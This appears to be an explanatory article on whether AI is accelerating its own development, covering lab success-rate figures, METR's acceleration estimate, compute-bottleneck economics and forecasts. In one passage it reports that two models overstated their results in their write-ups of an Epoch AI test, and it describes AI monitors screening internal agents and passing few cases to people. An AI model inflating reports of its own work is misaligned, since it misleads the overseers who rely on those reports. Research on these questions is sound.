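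OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

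| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

A success rate of 46% per task still leaves a lot for people to do. At that rate, an agent would complete a project of five such tasks unaided only about 2% of the time, assuming success on one task didn't affect the others.

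### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level 4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the full scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement).

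More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean Claude builds a quarter of its successor alone.

It also doesn't measure how much faster the whole process has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

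### What the figures don't measure

Anthropic based its 26% figure on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. In its September report, OpenAI also used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded, and it left out those with an uncertain outcome.

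Success rates can rise because researchers give their agents different tasks. OpenAI warned that this might explain part of the rise in its own rates, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The choice of tasks could also lower success rates, if researchers give better agents harder problems.

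The amount of code is an even less direct measure. Anthropic says an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what the increase implies about the speed of research. If a researcher spends half her time on code and half on other work, and every result needs fixed amounts of both, she could at most double her results and her code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase must therefore mean that people now use more code for each result. One person discussing Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

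Researchers' own estimates are higher but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, The Indian Express reports. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

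### Is the next model arriving sooner?

The most relevant measure for a chain of successors is how quickly the models themselves improve. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. It found that Anthropic's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

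METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

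This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the development of its successors, but readers can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could help others go faster too.

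According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even if the estimate is right, it shows one increase in speed, and a recursive chain would need later models to keep raising that speed.

### Tests of whole research projects

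Laboratories choose which tasks to give their agents and which results to publish. In controlled tests, every agent gets the same task, and the most useful tests require something that isn't in the model's training data.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

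Like Anthropic's speed test, the task had a measurable goal. But existing code can be made faster through many small improvements, and a program can time each one immediately, while a new training method may show no benefit until several of its parts work together. Models can therefore be superhuman at one kind of measurable research and poor at another.

Many research questions don't come with a score, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks with checkable answers can't show whether agents can handle them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two good papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. They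 did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. But the agents were too slow to abandon failed ideas, and a reader could see that without sharing those preferences.

A-Evolve-Training is a more encouraging case. The system ran four rounds of training on a model with 30 billion weights. It also did part of the analysis by detecting that its measure had failed and its record scores were unreliable, though it needed an outside test to do so.

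### Anthropic's safety researchers

Nine Claude agents came closest to carrying out a complete research project when they outdid two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $22.50 per hour.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The problem was well suited to automation because its score had a clear minimum and maximum. The agents were much better than the researchers at finding methods that scored well. But those methods didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, and building a successor would require methods that do.

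### Where people still act as teachers

People not only set tasks for agents but also correct them as they work. In OpenAI's figures for the first seven months of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers told the company that agents sometimes produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

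OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but hadn't worked well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are recollections, but the researchers had good reason to notice what the agents contributed.

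Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest the next step, showing them only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

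But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, which meant that many alternatives would have looked better. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do.

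Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learned to choose problems well. Major new ideas are years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks, and fixing it. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions, each of them could guide far more work. This is plausible, but the overall speed would then depend more on the work still left to people. Anthropic already finds that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

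AI is also taking over some of the checking. People still have the final say, but over a shrinking part of what AI agents do. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Other AI systems monitored them and passed only about 50 cases a week to people.

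### Does computing power limit the chain?

Better AI can supply more researchers, but they all need computing power for their experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a limit on progress that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers leave little of it idle. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed.

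What matters is whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Good researchers might learn more from small tests, for example, or avoid experiments that won't tell them anything. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily one input can replace another. If L is the amount of research labour and C the amount of computing, both set to 1 today, a simple model is:

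research output = (½ L^*r* + ½ C^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI multiplies the labour while computing stays the same. The results depend almost entirely on σ:

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 266 times | just under 2 times |

A chain of AI researchers could speed up greatly without new chips if the higher value is right, but would soon have to wait for more chips if the lower one is.

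Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two conflicting answers. Their first model counts all the computing power available for research and implies that labour can easily replace computing. The second also considers that experiments at the scale of leading models keep getting more expensive, and implies that labour and computing are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

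Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much computing power, but training a leading AI model also takes ten times as much as before. In the first of the two models, the laboratory's computing has grown tenfold, but in the second it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which one is right depends on whether discoveries made with small AI models also work in large ones. Anthropic's agent experiment suggests that they sometimes don't.

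Four companies provide little data for such an estimate, and the period studied ends before agents were doing much research. METR's more recent study found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would significantly slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in this conclusion. A year without a bottleneck would also be little evidence about whether a long chain of successors would run into one.

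### What people expect

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He based this partly on a METR graph showing that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

Some people expect full automation sooner. Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and would do so no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But that trend covers only six months, during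 which the measure rose from under 1% to 26%, and the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, so the company could meet this target without a closed loop. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that, by late 2027, Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated or accelerated AI research. This forecast and the 60% forecast are about different events, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

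John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no great creative leaps. Anthropic thinks AI will probably do most of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results. It also thinks full automation is plausible. It says progress could level off but doesn't expect it to.

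In *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written for a European Parliament report, the computer scientist Peter Bentley called it a myth that an AI could make itself superintelligent by modifying itself. He argued that intelligence develops only in response to new challenges, and that greater intelligence needs more testing. His argument is strongest against a program that rewrites itself in isolation. AI laboratories constantly give their models new challenges and tests, which the models now help to write.
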